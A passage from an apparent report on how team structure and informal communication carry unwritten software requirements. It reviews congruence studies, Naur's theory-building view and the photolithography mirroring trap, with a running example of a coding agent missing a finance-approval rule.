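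Of the new requirements that crossed team boundaries, 18% in the storage project and 15% in the car project involved two people who had not needed to coordinate in the previous three months. A programmer in that position may not know that the other person's work matters, let alone what that person would object to.

Same-team congruence fell significantly over time in both projects. The companies had given each component to a single team, which should keep most dependencies inside teams, but dependencies appeared that the companies had not foreseen when they divided the work. Congruence in the storage project never exceeded 0.421, so at least 58% of the required pairs belonged to different teams.

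In the storage project, the 18 people who made half of all the changes became good at reaching the right colleagues through chat and comments. Their tasks needed more coordination across teams than other people's did. The other developers used the same tools but never reached high congruence in them. Cataldo and colleagues had already noticed in 2006 that the most productive developers changed how they used electronic media and became more congruent. Knowing whom to ask may have made these people productive, but developers who make many changes also get to know more colleagues, and the data fit either explanation.

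### Organizational measures in Windows Vista

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) predicted which parts of Windows Vista would fail after release, without calculating congruence. They used Microsoft's records of who had edited each part and where those engineers stood in the company's hierarchy. Their measures included how many engineers had edited a part, how many of those had since left the company, and how far up the hierarchy one had to go to find a manager whose staff had made most of the edits. These organizational measures predicted failures more accurately than measures of the code itself, such as its complexity or how much of it had changed.

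This is good evidence that a company can learn something about its software from its organization chart. It is weaker evidence about coordination, because the researchers did not observe who talked to whom. Departures are suggestive evidence, since engineers who leave take unwritten knowledge with them. But Microsoft may also have sent many engineers from distant departments to parts of the software that already had problems.

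### Builds at IBM

Kwan, Schröter and Damian (2011), in *Does Socio-Technical Congruence Have an Effect on Software Build Success?*, expected to confirm the benefits of congruence at IBM, but their results were mixed. They studied the team behind Rational Team Concert, a product that programmers use to plan, store and discuss their code. The team had 151 active developers at seven sites, who used the product for their own work. The study measured whether builds succeeded. A build turns the current code into a working program and tests it, and it fails if the code does not compile or a test finds an error.

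Kwan's dissertation, *The Study of Socio-technical Coordination Using A Socio-technical Congruence Model* (2011), treats two developers as needing to coordinate if both changed the same file for the same build, and as coordinating if both commented on the same task. Of 191 builds, 131 succeeded and 60 failed. Average congruence was only 0.33, so on average two thirds of the pairs who needed to coordinate had not commented on the same task.

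The effect of congruence depended on the type of build. Continuous builds, which combine one site's latest changes with stable components from elsewhere, succeeded more often when congruence was higher. Late in the project, integration builds, which combine the latest work from every site, succeeded less often when congruence was higher. The researchers also measured the size of each gap by comparing how interdependent two people's work was with how much they had communicated. They expected large gaps in failed builds but found them in successful ones.

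These results are tentative. Kwan's data included only 14 integration builds, which is few for a model with 19 terms. In a simpler model, which assumed that congruence had the same effect on every type of build and at every date, congruence had no significant effect. The result for integration builds is a reason to doubt that more communication always helps, but I would not conclude that communication does harm.

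Of the 32 builds in which no required pair had communicated, 30 succeeded, as did 26 of the 28 in which every required pair had. Of the 131 builds with scores in between, only 75 (57%) succeeded. This is more likely due to build size than to partial coordination being worse than none. A build with only one required pair must have a congruence of either 0 or 1, and small builds seldom fail. Kwan's counts are consistent with this explanation. The 30 successful builds with zero congruence contained about 20 links between tasks and code changes each, while the two that failed contained about 130 each. The number of contributors was also a strong predictor in its own right, and the estimated chance of success fell below 10% for builds with more than 30 contributors.

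Kwan offers other reasons why a team could succeed with so little recorded coordination. The product was modular, so two people could often edit the same file without affecting each other. A shared dashboard also notified developers when a colleague changed something relevant to their work, which may have replaced many conversations. Kwan estimates that with these aids the team needed a congruence of only 0.2 or 0.3.

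### Open-source projects

Wagstrom and Herbsleb examined 5,800 repaired bugs in ten projects from GNOME, an open-source desktop environment. They counted two developers as coordinating if they had exchanged archived email or commented on the same bug reports. They estimated that a bug whose developers had a congruence of 1 took about a third less time to repair than one whose developers had a congruence of 0. But their model explained only 5% of the variation in repair times.

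They then split the ratio into its two parts and got a result they did not expect. Each additional coordination requirement was associated with a repair time about 19% shorter, while each additional requirement that the developer had met was associated with a time about 4% longer. If coordination caused the faster repairs, meeting more requirements should have gone with shorter times. Developers with high congruence also tended to have many requirements, so the original result may reflect who these developers were more than whom they talked to. A person whose files many others depend on is probably a central member of the project who knows the code well.

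*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test on 25 open-source projects, including Hadoop, Spark and Subversion. It measured how often a pattern occurred in which two developers work on the same file, or on two related files, and also communicate through a mailing list or issue tracker. It compared this frequency with the number of bugs and with churn, the amount of code that developers add and rewrite. It also checked whether congruence at one time went with better or worse results later, and whether results at one time went with higher or lower congruence later.

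Mauerer and colleagues found no relation between congruence and bugs or churn in any of these comparisons. Any effect was orders of magnitude smaller than that of other factors, and they conclude that industrial teams should not put much effort into optimizing congruence. Their data don't fully support that recommendation, because they studied open-source projects, where people coordinate through public archives and the code itself. The commercial projects with positive results were organized quite differently. The researchers also acknowledge that congruence might affect outcomes they did not measure. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that closing gaps improves software everywhere.

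### Whether coordination causes the better results

None of these studies changed who talked to whom to measure the effect. A stronger test would alert a random selection of developers to their coordination gaps and compare their work with everyone else's. Without such a test, task difficulty is a serious confounder that can bias the results in either direction.

Hard problems make people communicate more, which can make communication look harmful. If Ana's change goes smoothly, she may never contact Ben, but if the ledger fails, they will exchange messages all afternoon. Kwan suggests this as a reason for the small gaps in failed builds, and it could also explain the slower repairs at GNOME. Same-team congruence has the opposite bias. A simple change often stays within one team's files, so it gets a high score and also finishes quickly, even if nobody communicates. Cataldo and Herbsleb allowed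 for the number of files changed, the developers' experience and whether they worked in different places, which should remove part of this bias, but two changes to five files each can still differ greatly in difficulty.

Measurements can also miss communication that researchers have no record of. The engineers on the car project mainly used telephone and email, and the researchers had records of neither. IBM's developers could talk in person or by instant message. Their custom was to write up these discussions as comments for colleagues elsewhere, but no one could check how often they did. Colleagues who share a room probably leave the fewest records, so a score based on written comments may show gaps where people coordinate most easily. Such a score also misses people who read a comment without replying. If Chloe reads Ana's comment, finds nothing wrong and doesn't reply, the coordination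 worked, but she does not appear in the record.

The studies also used the word congruence for rather different quantities.

| Study | Who needs to coordinate | Evidence that they did | Higher congruence went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataldo and Herbsleb | People whose files had changed together before | Shared team or location; also comments and chat in one project | Faster requests, fewer failures |
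| Wagstrom and Herbsleb | People whose files had changed together before | Archived email and bug comments | Faster repairs |
| Kwan and colleagues | People who changed the same file for one build | Comments on the same task | More success in continuous builds, less in late integration builds |
| Mauerer and colleagues | People working on the same file or related files | Mailing lists and issue trackers | No difference in bugs or churn |

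Some of the disagreement may come from these definitions rather than from the effects of coordination. Kwan notes that two edits to the same file were often unrelated, in which case the supposed coordination gap was harmless. The basic formula also gives no credit for conversations between people whose parts depend on each other only indirectly. According to Cataldo and Herbsleb, Sosa and colleagues found that such conversations occur in complex product development and tend to improve quality.

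None of the studies recorded whether a change broke a rule that a colleague could have pointed out. At the shop, a build with the new cancel button would succeed, since the code compiles and the agent's test passes. The missing finance approval would show up as a field defect only if someone noticed the payment and reported it as a software fault. The results on failures are the closest available evidence, but a field defect may equally be an ordinary programming mistake that no conversation would have prevented.

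Finally, matrix A leaves out people who edit no files, as the mirroring matrices do. In another part of the dissertation, Kwan read email from five technical members of a project with staff in Brazil and the United States. In 35% of the threads, somebody brought in a person not on the original message, and in 58% of those threads at least one newcomer replied. The coordinators who looked after the project's servers had no tasks in the project plan, yet they communicated with the developers more often than the managers or testers did.

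In one case, a new project manager sent an order to postpone a database upgrade planned for that weekend. A developer with about three years on the project noticed that several contractors working on the upgrade were not among the recipients. The developer forwarded the order to them and told the manager to include them in future.

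## How team structure can carry requirements

The developer who forwarded the order gave the contractors information they needed. Team structure can serve as part of a specification only if the content of such messages matters and people depend on the structure to receive them.

### What a specification channel is

Team structure acts as a specification channel if changing who talks to whom or who reviews whose work changes which requirements reach the code, even though every document stays the same. "Documents" means everything the programmer can read before changing the code, including tests and existing code. Researchers have no agreed name for this effect, so the term and definition are this report's own.

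Suppose the shop has a rule that Ben must review any change that affects the ledger. The ticket, the four files and the tests are the same as before, but Ben now sees the pull request, asks where finance approves large refunds, and gets the approval step added. The rule does not mention refunds, but it ensures that Ben, who knows the requirement, sees the change.

Information theory offers another way to state the claim. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let R be the requirements that apply to a change, D the documents, and S the interactions between people, including what they said. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about R that remains after reading D, and H(R|D,S) is what remains after also learning S. The difference is the information that the interactions add:

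I(R;S|D) = H(R|D) − H(R|D,S)

The claim is that this quantity is above zero. Suppose the documents leave Ana with two unrelated yes-or-no questions: whether large refunds need approval, and whether the support screen must change at once. If she considers each answer equally likely, her uncertainty is 2 bits. Talking to Ben answers the first question and removes one bit, and talking to Chloe answers the second and removes the other. If the ticket had already included the finance rule, Ben's answer would add no information, so documents and conversations can substitute for each other.

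In practice, the odds are seldom so even. If Ana gave the finance rule only a 10% chance of existing, her uncertainty would be 0.47 bits. She would have less reason to ask Ben, although her estimate would be further from the truth.

One version of the claim can hold without the other. A reviewer might remind Ana of a rule in a document she forgot to open. Changing the reviewer would then change the code, but I(R;S|D) would be zero because D already contained the rule. If Ben instead mentions the finance rule and Ana forgets it, the conversation adds information that never reaches the code. A full specification channel has to supply something the documents lack and affect the finished change.

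This differs from the effect in Conway's law. If checkout and refunds are entangled because Ana owns both, the organization has shaped the design without anyone passing on a requirement. It also differs from skill, since Ana would write readable code on any team, and from culture. If everyone at the shop tests changes before release, Ana will too, whoever reviews her work. But culture can affect how well a channel works, for instance by making junior staff afraid to object.

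### The argument in steps

The argument that coding agents lose something when they take over a programmer's task has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Documents, tests and existing code omit some requirements that apply to a change.
2. Programmers fill some of these gaps by consulting colleagues, or because colleagues correct them.
3. Team structure affects which colleagues they reach.
4. What they learn enters the code without the reason for it.
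5. Therefore, anyone who receives only the documents and the code lacks part of the specification.

The conclusion depends mainly on the omissions. The premises about colleagues and structure explain why a company may never have noticed these omissions, since its staff were supplying what was missing.

### What documents leave out

Some of the best evidence of missing requirements comes from *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code* (Herbsleb and Grinter, 1999), a study of a Lucent Technologies department that was developing a telephony product in Germany and the United Kingdom. The German engineers had worked together for years, while the British site was new. Herbsleb and Grinter interviewed ten managers and technical leads about working across sites, then held eight more interviews about integration, the stage at which developers assemble the parts. They also read project documents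 and the sites' own review of their first release.

The developers had specified interfaces mainly with diagrams showing the order in which components exchange messages. The diagrams left out details such as message types and assumptions about performance. While the groups waited for each other's components, they wrote simulators, programs that stand in for a missing part. A simulator behaves as its author expects the real part to, so each group tested its work against its own assumptions. The developers discovered the conflicts only when they connected the real components.

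In many cases developers foresaw a conflict and agreed on a refinement with the person responsible for the other component, but they usually did not record it. One developer had an informal agreement that, for performance reasons, another component would check all data before sending it to his. The testers did not know about the agreement, so they sent his component bad data and filed a series of bug reports. The project lost much time on this and similar cases.

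Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, compared written records with participants' accounts more systematically. They reconstructed the histories of ten recently closed bugs at Microsoft, nine of which they had picked at random. They started with the entry in the bug database, added an automated search of email and other repositories, then read all this evidence closely themselves, and finally interviewed the people involved, 26 in all. Adding up the events they list for the ten bugs gives these totals:

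| Evidence used | Events found | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|
| Bug database entry | 103 | 17% |
| Automated search of other records added | 315 | 51% |
| Close reading by a person added | 519 | 84% |
| Interviews added | 617 | 100% |

Three large bugs account for about four fifths of the events, so the percentages don't describe a typical bug well. The database entries were incomplete in all ten cases and wrong or misleading in seven. In nine cases, even the full set of electronic records omitted important details.

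The table also counts partly against the argument. A patient reader with access to everything found most of the events without interviewing anyone. In 2009 that reader had to be a person, but a language model could now do much of the work. Reasons were harder to recover than events. In one case, a customer trying a test version reported an installation problem, and the team closed the bug as "by design", meaning the software behaved as intended. The entry had no link to a specification stating this intention. The team had been deciding such cases in daily meetings, where most bugs got a minute or less.

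The researchers also surveyed Microsoft staff about the last bug each had helped to resolve. Of the 110 who replied, 26% said that the entry's account of the root cause was incomplete, inaccurate or missing. Only 7% of the people invited took part, so this figure is rough. The study shows that the records were poor, but a missing event or cause is not necessarily a missing requirement, so we can't tell how many of the omissions would have led a later programmer to make an unacceptable change.

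For *A Field Study of the Software Design Process for Large Systems* (1988), Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe interviewed staff on 17 large projects. They traced problems with productivity and quality to communication breakdowns, changing or conflicting requirements, and the "thin spread" of application domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the activity that the software serves. In passages that Johnson quotes on a wiki page of the same title, they report that customers too seldom gave developers the scenarios of use they needed. On about a third of the projects, one or two designers who knew the domain unusually well had remarkable control over the outcome. A Bell Labs abstract, *Managing Design Knowledge to Provide Assistance to Large-Scale Software Development* (1992), describes much of the relevant knowledge on large projects as "folklore" that only human experts can supply.

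These organizations may simply have documented their work badly. Herbsleb and Grinter partly answer this objection by pointing out that many of the refinements at Lucent depended on knowledge that developers gained while designing, so nobody could have written them into the original specification. But the developer with the data-checking agreement could have recorded it afterwards in one sentence. The studies support the claim that documents regularly omit requirements, but they don't show that these omissions are unavoidable.

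### Asking and being corrected

A programmer can ask about a gap only after noticing it. One of Herbsleb and Grinter's interviewees was chatting with a co-worker when they discovered that they had contradictory assumptions about which circuit board would carry a chip. They settled the matter in minutes. Neither had known there was a reason to contact the other, so a tool that made contact easier would not have helped. *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination* (Herbsleb, 2016), a later summary of this research, calls such gaps "unknown unknowns" and identifies regular informal conversation as a way to uncover them. A reviewer may also notice an omission that the author did not suspect.

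*The Role of Domain Knowledge and Cross-Functional Communication in Socio-Technical Coordination* (Damian, Helms and colleagues, 2013) describes people filling gaps in two projects at a large IT company. The researchers spent three months on site and surveyed the staff about whom they contacted and why. They treated two people as needing to coordinate if they worked on the same or related requirements, so the study's networks included testers, analysts and customers, whom the studies of code leave out.

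In the first project, which maintained shipping software, a lead developer had to upgrade a component. The lead consulted a developer who wasn't assigned to that release, because they knew how the new technology worked in the customer's environment. In the second project, which covered about a hundred applications, a tester suspected that a defect affected critical functionality. Company rules required him to go through his team leader, who was away that day, so he asked a requirements analyst directly. The defect would have significantly delayed a milestone, and he was later praised for acting.

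These examples show that the mechanism exists, but they don't show how reliable it is. In *Coordination in Large-Scale Software Development*, Poile, Begel and colleagues (2009) surveyed 775 Microsoft engineers, 67% of whom found, at least occasionally, that somebody had changed work they depended on without their knowledge. One lead developer described colleagues who had changed an interface, believing that it would affect nobody, and something broke. Interviews also tend to bring out memorable incidents, and people have less reason to remember gaps that they filled with a lucky guess or that never mattered. A colleague's correction can also pass on a rule that the company no longer needs.

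### How structure affects whom people reach

At Lucent, distance reduced contact between developers. They often could not find out who was responsible for a component at the other site, so they looked for names at the bottom of web pages or asked an architect. The sites' time zones were only one hour apart, but they shared few working hours because the Germans started and finished earlier and the two sites had lunch at different times. One developer estimated that people at a single site could usually discuss and settle a small change within an hour. With two sites, a trivial change probably took a day and anything larger took several days or more. Developers therefore checked fewer of their assumptions with the other site, and some learned that colleagues there had made decisions affecting them without consulting them.

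Herbsleb reports that the group later found that work items in two Lucent organizations took about 2.5 times as long when they involved more than one site, after allowing for the size of the change and the number of files. Distance had no direct effect in the statistical model, but work across sites involved more people, and work with more people took longer. This may be because people assigned tasks to the wrong person at the other site and had to try again.

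Lucent's change control board is the case closest to the definition of a specification channel. The board decided which requested changes to make. Almost all its members came from one site and knew little about the new code at the other. They approved changes that caused problems in that code, and for a long time did not realize it. The project then added an architect from the other site, who brought requirements the board had been missing, and the problems largely went away. But this account is retrospective and includes no count of the problems, and relations between the sites were improving at the time for other reasons, such as long visits.

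*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) provides better causal evidence from software engineers at a Fortune 500 firm whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. According to an earlier draft, an engineer's building depended largely on which desks were free when she started. Some teams therefore shared a building and others were split between the two, for reasons that had little to do with their work. When the offices closed in 2020, the teams that shared a building lost more proximity than the split teams. Comparing how the two groups changed removes the influence of anything that affected both equally.

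Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2025) report that before the offices closed, engineers on teams in one building received 23.9% more comments on their code than engineers on teams split across buildings. Most of this advantage disappeared after the closure, and the decline came entirely from teammates' comments. In the 2026 version of the paper, which also uses the later return to the office, they estimate that sitting near teammates increases feedback by 18.3% and improves code quality. Younger and newer engineers gained most, while experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their team.

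This is strong evidence that something as simple as seating affects who gets corrected, but it doesn't show what the corrections were about. Ana might learn from a comment on her code that finance has to approve large refunds, or only that a variable needs a clearer name.

People also ignore the official structure when it gets in their way, so an organization chart does not determine whom a programmer contacts. In the second project that Damian and colleagues studied, managers allowed developers, testers and analysts to contact each other only through their leaders. Yet 53% of the communication links were between people whose tasks depended on each other but who were not supposed to contact each other directly. In the shipping project, which had looser rules, the figure was 25%.

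The rules had more influence between people whose tasks did not depend on each other. In both projects, almost three quarters of the links between such people followed the official structure. This matters because the person who knows about an unwritten requirement may have no task connected with the change. At the shop, a member of the finance department shares no work with Ana and would probably hear about the cancel button only through a formal route.

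### Code as a record of past conversations

One objection is that the code records the result of each conversation. If Ben persuades Ana to add an approval step, the next programmer can read it in the code without talking to Ben. Old code would then contain many requirements that people first passed on in person, and a careful reader could learn most of the specification from it.

Lucent's documents fell behind as developers changed the software under time pressure, until the code was the only accurate description left. The second project in Damian and colleagues' study began with no documentation on what the applications did, and the new team in Brazil could not contact the original designers. Over four months, the developers and their leaders worked out from the software what each application was supposed to do, and users in the United States helped them understand what the original designers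 had intended. The company considered the project a success, on time and within budget.

A programmer reading the code at Lucent could see that the component did not check its incoming data, but could not tell whether its author had forgotten the check or had agreed with a colleague to leave it out. Similarly, the code for an approval step on refunds above $500 would not show whether finance chose the figure or Ana made it up. A test can catch a change to the step, but it does not show who wants the step or who may change it.

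Some requirements don't appear in the code. If the shop has decided never to email customers about failed payments, it simply doesn't build that feature, and the code looks the same as if nobody had considered the idea. Requirements that matter only for a new kind of change are also absent. Before the cancellation ticket, the shop may never have needed to pay out a large refund automatically, so no earlier conversation would have led anyone to add an approval step.

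Many programmers record their reasons in comments, test names or the messages they attach to changes. Losing those reasons is still common, but a company can change its practice. In Aranda and Venolia's survey, 23% of the bugs fixed by changing code had no link from the bug's entry to the change, so a reader starting from the entry could not go straight to the fix.

The Lucent study also describes developers who were in the same position as an agent that has only documents and code. When a developer left, the successor inherited both but did not know about the informal refinements. Herbsleb and Grinter report that this caused difficulties on a number of occasions. Their report supports the argument's conclusion, although they do not say how often successors avoided the problem by working out a refinement from the code.

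### Naur's view that some knowledge cannot be written down

The argument so far assumes only that people leave some requirements unwritten. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the stronger claim that the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' minds, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

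According to Naur, programmers who have a theory of their program know more than any document contains, in at least three ways. They can explain how each part relates to the real-world activity it supports. They can say why each part is the way it is. When somebody asks for a change, they can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

Naur's main example is a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend. The second group received the full code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, it still proposed additions that ignored facilities in the existing design, even though the documentation discussed them at length. The first group spotted these cases at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler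 without the first group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it ineffective.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He calls rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible". New programmers have to work closely with people who already have it, much as a student learns a musical instrument under a teacher. If he is right, programmers can learn part of what they need to know only through working relationships.

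Naur argues that recognizing a relevant similarity, like recognizing a face or a tune, cannot be reduced to rules. This may be true, but it does not show that documents are insufficient, because people learn to recognize faces from examples, without rules, and a repository contains thousands of examples of past changes. The evidence is also thin, since Naur relies on personal experience and firsthand reports from others. The compiler example shows that one group of readers missed what the documents said, but not that every reader would have.

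Most of the requirements in this section are easy to state, such as "Finance approves large refunds." Naur's view fits the judgments needed to apply such a rule better than it fits the rule itself. Suppose the shop starts offering store credit instead of repayment. Someone who understands why finance wants to approve refunds can probably say whether the rule should cover credit too, but someone who has only read the rule may not be able to. Writing down the rule's purpose would help in this case, but another case may depend on something the writer did not think to mention.

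### What congruence research leaves untested

Herbsleb's theory of coordination comes close to describing a specification channel. In this theory, a software project is a large set of decisions, each with limited options, and a set of constraints on which options can go together. Each decision belongs to one person, and each person knows only some of the constraints. At the shop, Ana decides whether the cancel button issues a refund immediately or only after approval. Ben knows that large refunds have to wait for approval. Unless Ana learns this, she can choose immediate refunds without noticing a conflict.

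Herbsleb and colleagues tested this theory in their congruence studies, using files in place of decisions because nobody can list every decision in a project. Herbsleb argues that it is enough to record whether two people coordinated, because those who did very probably know about the constraint between them. To test the claim about specification channels, researchers would have to test that assumption. In *A Theory of Shared Understanding for Software Organizations*, Aranda (2010) criticizes such research for treating interaction as communication, and for assuming that team members share the same goals and understand them in the same way.

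The congruence results fit the premises that programmers get help from colleagues and that team structure affects which colleagues they reach. But teams would also finish requests faster if colleagues mainly helped each other find bugs, or agreed on who would edit a file first. The studies did not examine what the documents omitted or whether the code preserved the reasons for a change, so they cannot support those premises.

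Damian and colleagues went further by asking people which requirement each contact concerned and whether its purpose was to clarify the requirement, negotiate it, pass on a change to it or coordinate activities. Of the pairs who needed to coordinate, 64% did so in the shipping project and 58% in the other. People without a task dependency accounted for 21% of the communication links in the shipping project, which had up-to-date documentation, and 38% in the other, which had started with none. One would expect this difference if conversations replace missing documents, but the evidence is only suggestive because there were just two projects, which also differed in size, rules and experience. The survey also didn't record what anyone learned from a conversation.

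To test this directly, researchers would need code changes whose unwritten requirements they already knew. They could give every programmer the same documents, assign reviewers at random, and check which requirements the finished code satisfied. If the results depended on the reviewer, and the documents did not contain the requirements that made the difference, the team's structure would be carrying those requirements.

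## Which unwritten requirements the organization needs

An experiment with randomly assigned reviewers could show that a requirement reached the code through Ben, but not that the shop benefits from it. Reviewers also pass on habits, outdated rules and the results of old quarrels, so an organization may enforce unwritten requirements that it doesn't need.

### Three conditions at the shop

The organization needs finance to approve large refunds. Without that approval, a dishonest employee or a software fault could cost it thousands of dollars before anyone noticed.

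Suppose the refunds file also sends repayments to the bank only once a day, at midnight. This boundary made sense when the shop's old payment provider accepted only one batch a day. The current provider accepts repayments at any time, but Ana still rejects changes that would send them sooner, because refunds have always worked that way.

Suppose, finally, that the support screen keeps its own copy of every customer's address instead of using the checkout's. Years ago, two managers competing for the same promotion refused to rely on each other's data, so each had a copy built. The second copy is an accident of their rivalry. Reporting lines can also cause this kind of duplication, as when two teams build separate login pages because their managers never meet.

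A newcomer reading the code sees three unexplained behaviors, and colleagues may defend all three in review. Three questions help tell the behaviors apart, although the questions are rules of thumb with no research behind them.

| Condition | Can someone name the harm of removing it? | Would it survive a reorganization? | Would those affected endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance approval | Yes, unchecked payments | Yes, finance would want it from any team | Yes, though some customers wait longer |
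| Midnight repayments | Not since the shop changed providers | Perhaps, out of habit | No, customers want their money sooner |
| Two address copies | No | No, a single team would keep one copy | No, support staff see old addresses |

If someone can name the harm that dropping a requirement would cause, that is good evidence that the organization needs it. When nobody can name a harm, that is weaker evidence that the organization doesn't need it. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes a carmaker in the 1970s whose engineers used their traditional methods to design an engine hood in a new, lighter steel. In testing, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The engineers then realized that the old methods had worked well with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why". If someone had asked them earlier what harm dropping one of those methods would cause, they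 could not have answered. A boundary can also become useful for a new reason after the original one is gone. For example, the wait until midnight may give support staff time to stop a mistaken refund.

The question about reorganization is whether people in differently arranged teams would still want the condition. What happens to the code in a real reorganization can suggest the wrong answer. De Pauw describes companies with one team for each layer of an old system, such as the user interface and the database, where the system still needs the same work after managers move or close one of the teams. The second address copy could likewise remain after both managers are gone, because removing it takes effort. A real requirement can also disappear if the shop moves Ben to another project and nobody takes over his reviews.

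### The mirroring trap in photolithography

A real requirement can become obsolete while the teams that formed around it keep enforcing it. Those teams may also miss the requirement that should replace it. Colfer and Baldwin use the term "mirroring trap" for cases where a firm focuses on its current design and loses out to a new one from outside the firm.

Henderson and Clark explain the trap by separating knowledge of a product's components from architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the components work together. Their example is a firm that makes large ceiling fans. A more powerful motor would be an incremental improvement, while a move to central air conditioning would replace most of what the firm knows. A portable fan falls between these extremes. It has much the same motor, blade and controls, but its small size changes how they affect each other. Henderson and Clark call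 this an architectural innovation because it changes the links between components but not the basic idea behind each one.

Firms keep much of their architectural knowledge in habits of communication and attention. At a company that makes fans, for example, the motor and blade designers meet every week because their parts affect each other. The control designers learn to ask about the motor's power and ignore its materials. Engineers who want a quieter fan look first at the motor and its housing, because that worked before. These habits save effort while the design is stable, and people gradually stop noticing them. When the links between components change, the designers still meet every week but may discuss the wrong things.

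To see whether this happens in practice, Henderson and Clark spent two years studying the makers of photolithographic aligners. A chip factory prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, and the aligner holds the mask and wafer in position. The researchers collected sales and development costs for every product development project from 1962 to 1986, interviewed more than a hundred people, and asked them to correct the resulting histories. The core technology changed little, but four new architectures appeared, and a different firm led the market after each one. The shares below are of each generation's total sales up to 1986, adjusted for inflation.

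| Generation | Best-selling firm | Share | Best seller of the generation before | Its share of the new generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt | 44% | – | – |
| Proximity aligner | Canon | 67% | Cobilt | None listed |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | Canon | 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | Perkin-Elmer | 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% | GCA | 12% |

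The most detailed case is Kasper Instruments, which by 1973 supplied about half the market for contact aligners. A contact aligner presses the mask against the wafer during exposure, which can damage the mask. A proximity aligner leaves a small gap between them. Both machines have a mechanism that sets the gap, but a contact aligner uses it only while positioning the mask, so its accuracy has little effect on the result. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism must hold the mask parallel to the wafer at exactly the right distance, and how well it does this depends on how it fits together with the rest of the machine.

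Kasper offered the first proximity option in 1973 but treated it as a routine extension and only slightly modified the old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed their processing errors, which had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners. Its engineers later judged Canon's proximity aligner by the criteria they used for their own machines and called it "merely a copy". They overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism because they considered it unimportant. Kasper's sales fell steadily, and it left the industry in 1981.

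GCA also dismissed the machine made by its successor, Nikon, as a copy. GCA had organized its engineers by component, and communication between departments followed the architecture of its first stepper, a machine that prints the pattern on one area of the wafer after another. Nikon had changed how the optical system worked with the other parts, and few people at GCA were responsible for understanding such interactions. Even after GCA recognized the threat, it could not build a competitive machine.

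Henderson and Clark acknowledge that these firms had other problems. Kasper struggled with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and changed its top management several times. They chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect, and their interviewees already knew which firms had failed. Canon lost first place without collapsing, and still had 21% of the next generation. Colfer and Baldwin found the trap in only five of their 64 normative studies of industries and firms, though one of the five concerned design flaws that grounded two aircraft fleets. The photolithography study explains convincingly how the trap works, but it doesn't show how often firms fall into it.

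Software teams can make Kasper's mistake too. Suppose the shop starts letting other businesses sell through its site, so a refund may now have to come out of a seller's account. Ben reviews the change and asks about finance approval, as he always does, but nobody asks whether the shop has already paid the seller. A coding agent that had read all of Ben's comments would learn to ask about finance approval, but not whether the seller had already been paid.

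### Knowing more than one's own part

One defense is partial mirroring, in which people still divide the work by component but also learn about components other than their own. Colfer and Baldwin take the idea from research on firms that assemble complex products from many suppliers' parts. These firms "know more than they make" because they must understand what each supplier does to coordinate them all. The extra knowledge helps them find dependencies that the official division of work has missed. At the shop, Ben would learn how refunds and the support screen work even though he changes neither. Learning this takes time and uses some of the attention that dividing the work was meant to save.

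A company can also rearrange its teams to get the design it wants. Jonny LeRoy and Matt Simons of the consultancy ThoughtWorks named this the "inverse Conway maneuver" in 2010, according to de Pauw. The company decides how to divide the software, then forms teams along those lines and expects their communication to produce the design. If the shop wanted refunds to be independent of checkout, it would move the refunds file from Ana to someone else.

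De Pauw argues that the maneuver suits new systems and those with loosely connected parts. In an old, rigid system, the parts stay entangled no matter who owns them, so the company has to redesign the software as well. De Pauw is a consultant and offers no measurements, but a comparison in Colfer and Baldwin's review is consistent with the argument. Ford failed when it tried to move the design and testing of car modules to its suppliers quickly, while Hyundai moved more slowly and appeared to be succeeding. Before a company can separate modules, it has to find the dependencies between them, which management can't do just by announcing a change.

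A company can change a design without reorganizing. Teams at Black & Decker, Sony and Netscape produced modular products that, at least at first, did not match their organizations. Their managers and engineers made modularity a priority and worked against their usual habits.

The present teams may be the company's only source for some requirements, even if they are a poor guide to the design it needs, as the maneuver assumes. If the shop hands the refunds file to a new programmer, the code may become cleaner, but nobody may know why support staff need to see a cancellation at once. The shop should ask Ana, Ben and Chloe what they enforce, and what would go wrong without it, before it moves them.

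### Whose needs count

The three questions work best when everyone agrees. Suppose a sales manager wrote the cancellation ticket and wants to advertise instant refunds. Finance wants to approve large refunds first, and Chloe wants no refunds until her screen can show them. Each of them can name a harm that would follow if they lost the argument.

The firm and its customers may also disagree. The shop might know that the midnight schedule is unnecessary but keep it because the money stays in its account a little longer. The shop could name what it would lose without the schedule and would keep it through any reorganization, but customers who understood it would object. The shop can still overrule them, so it may need the schedule even if the schedule is unfair to customers, or even illegal. Asking the questions can reveal such a conflict, but someone with authority has to settle it.

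The companies that develop AI models publish rules that affect how an agent treats these people. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must increasingly go beyond their specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In OpenAI's view, instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value. Conversations, memories and other context also count as evidence, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

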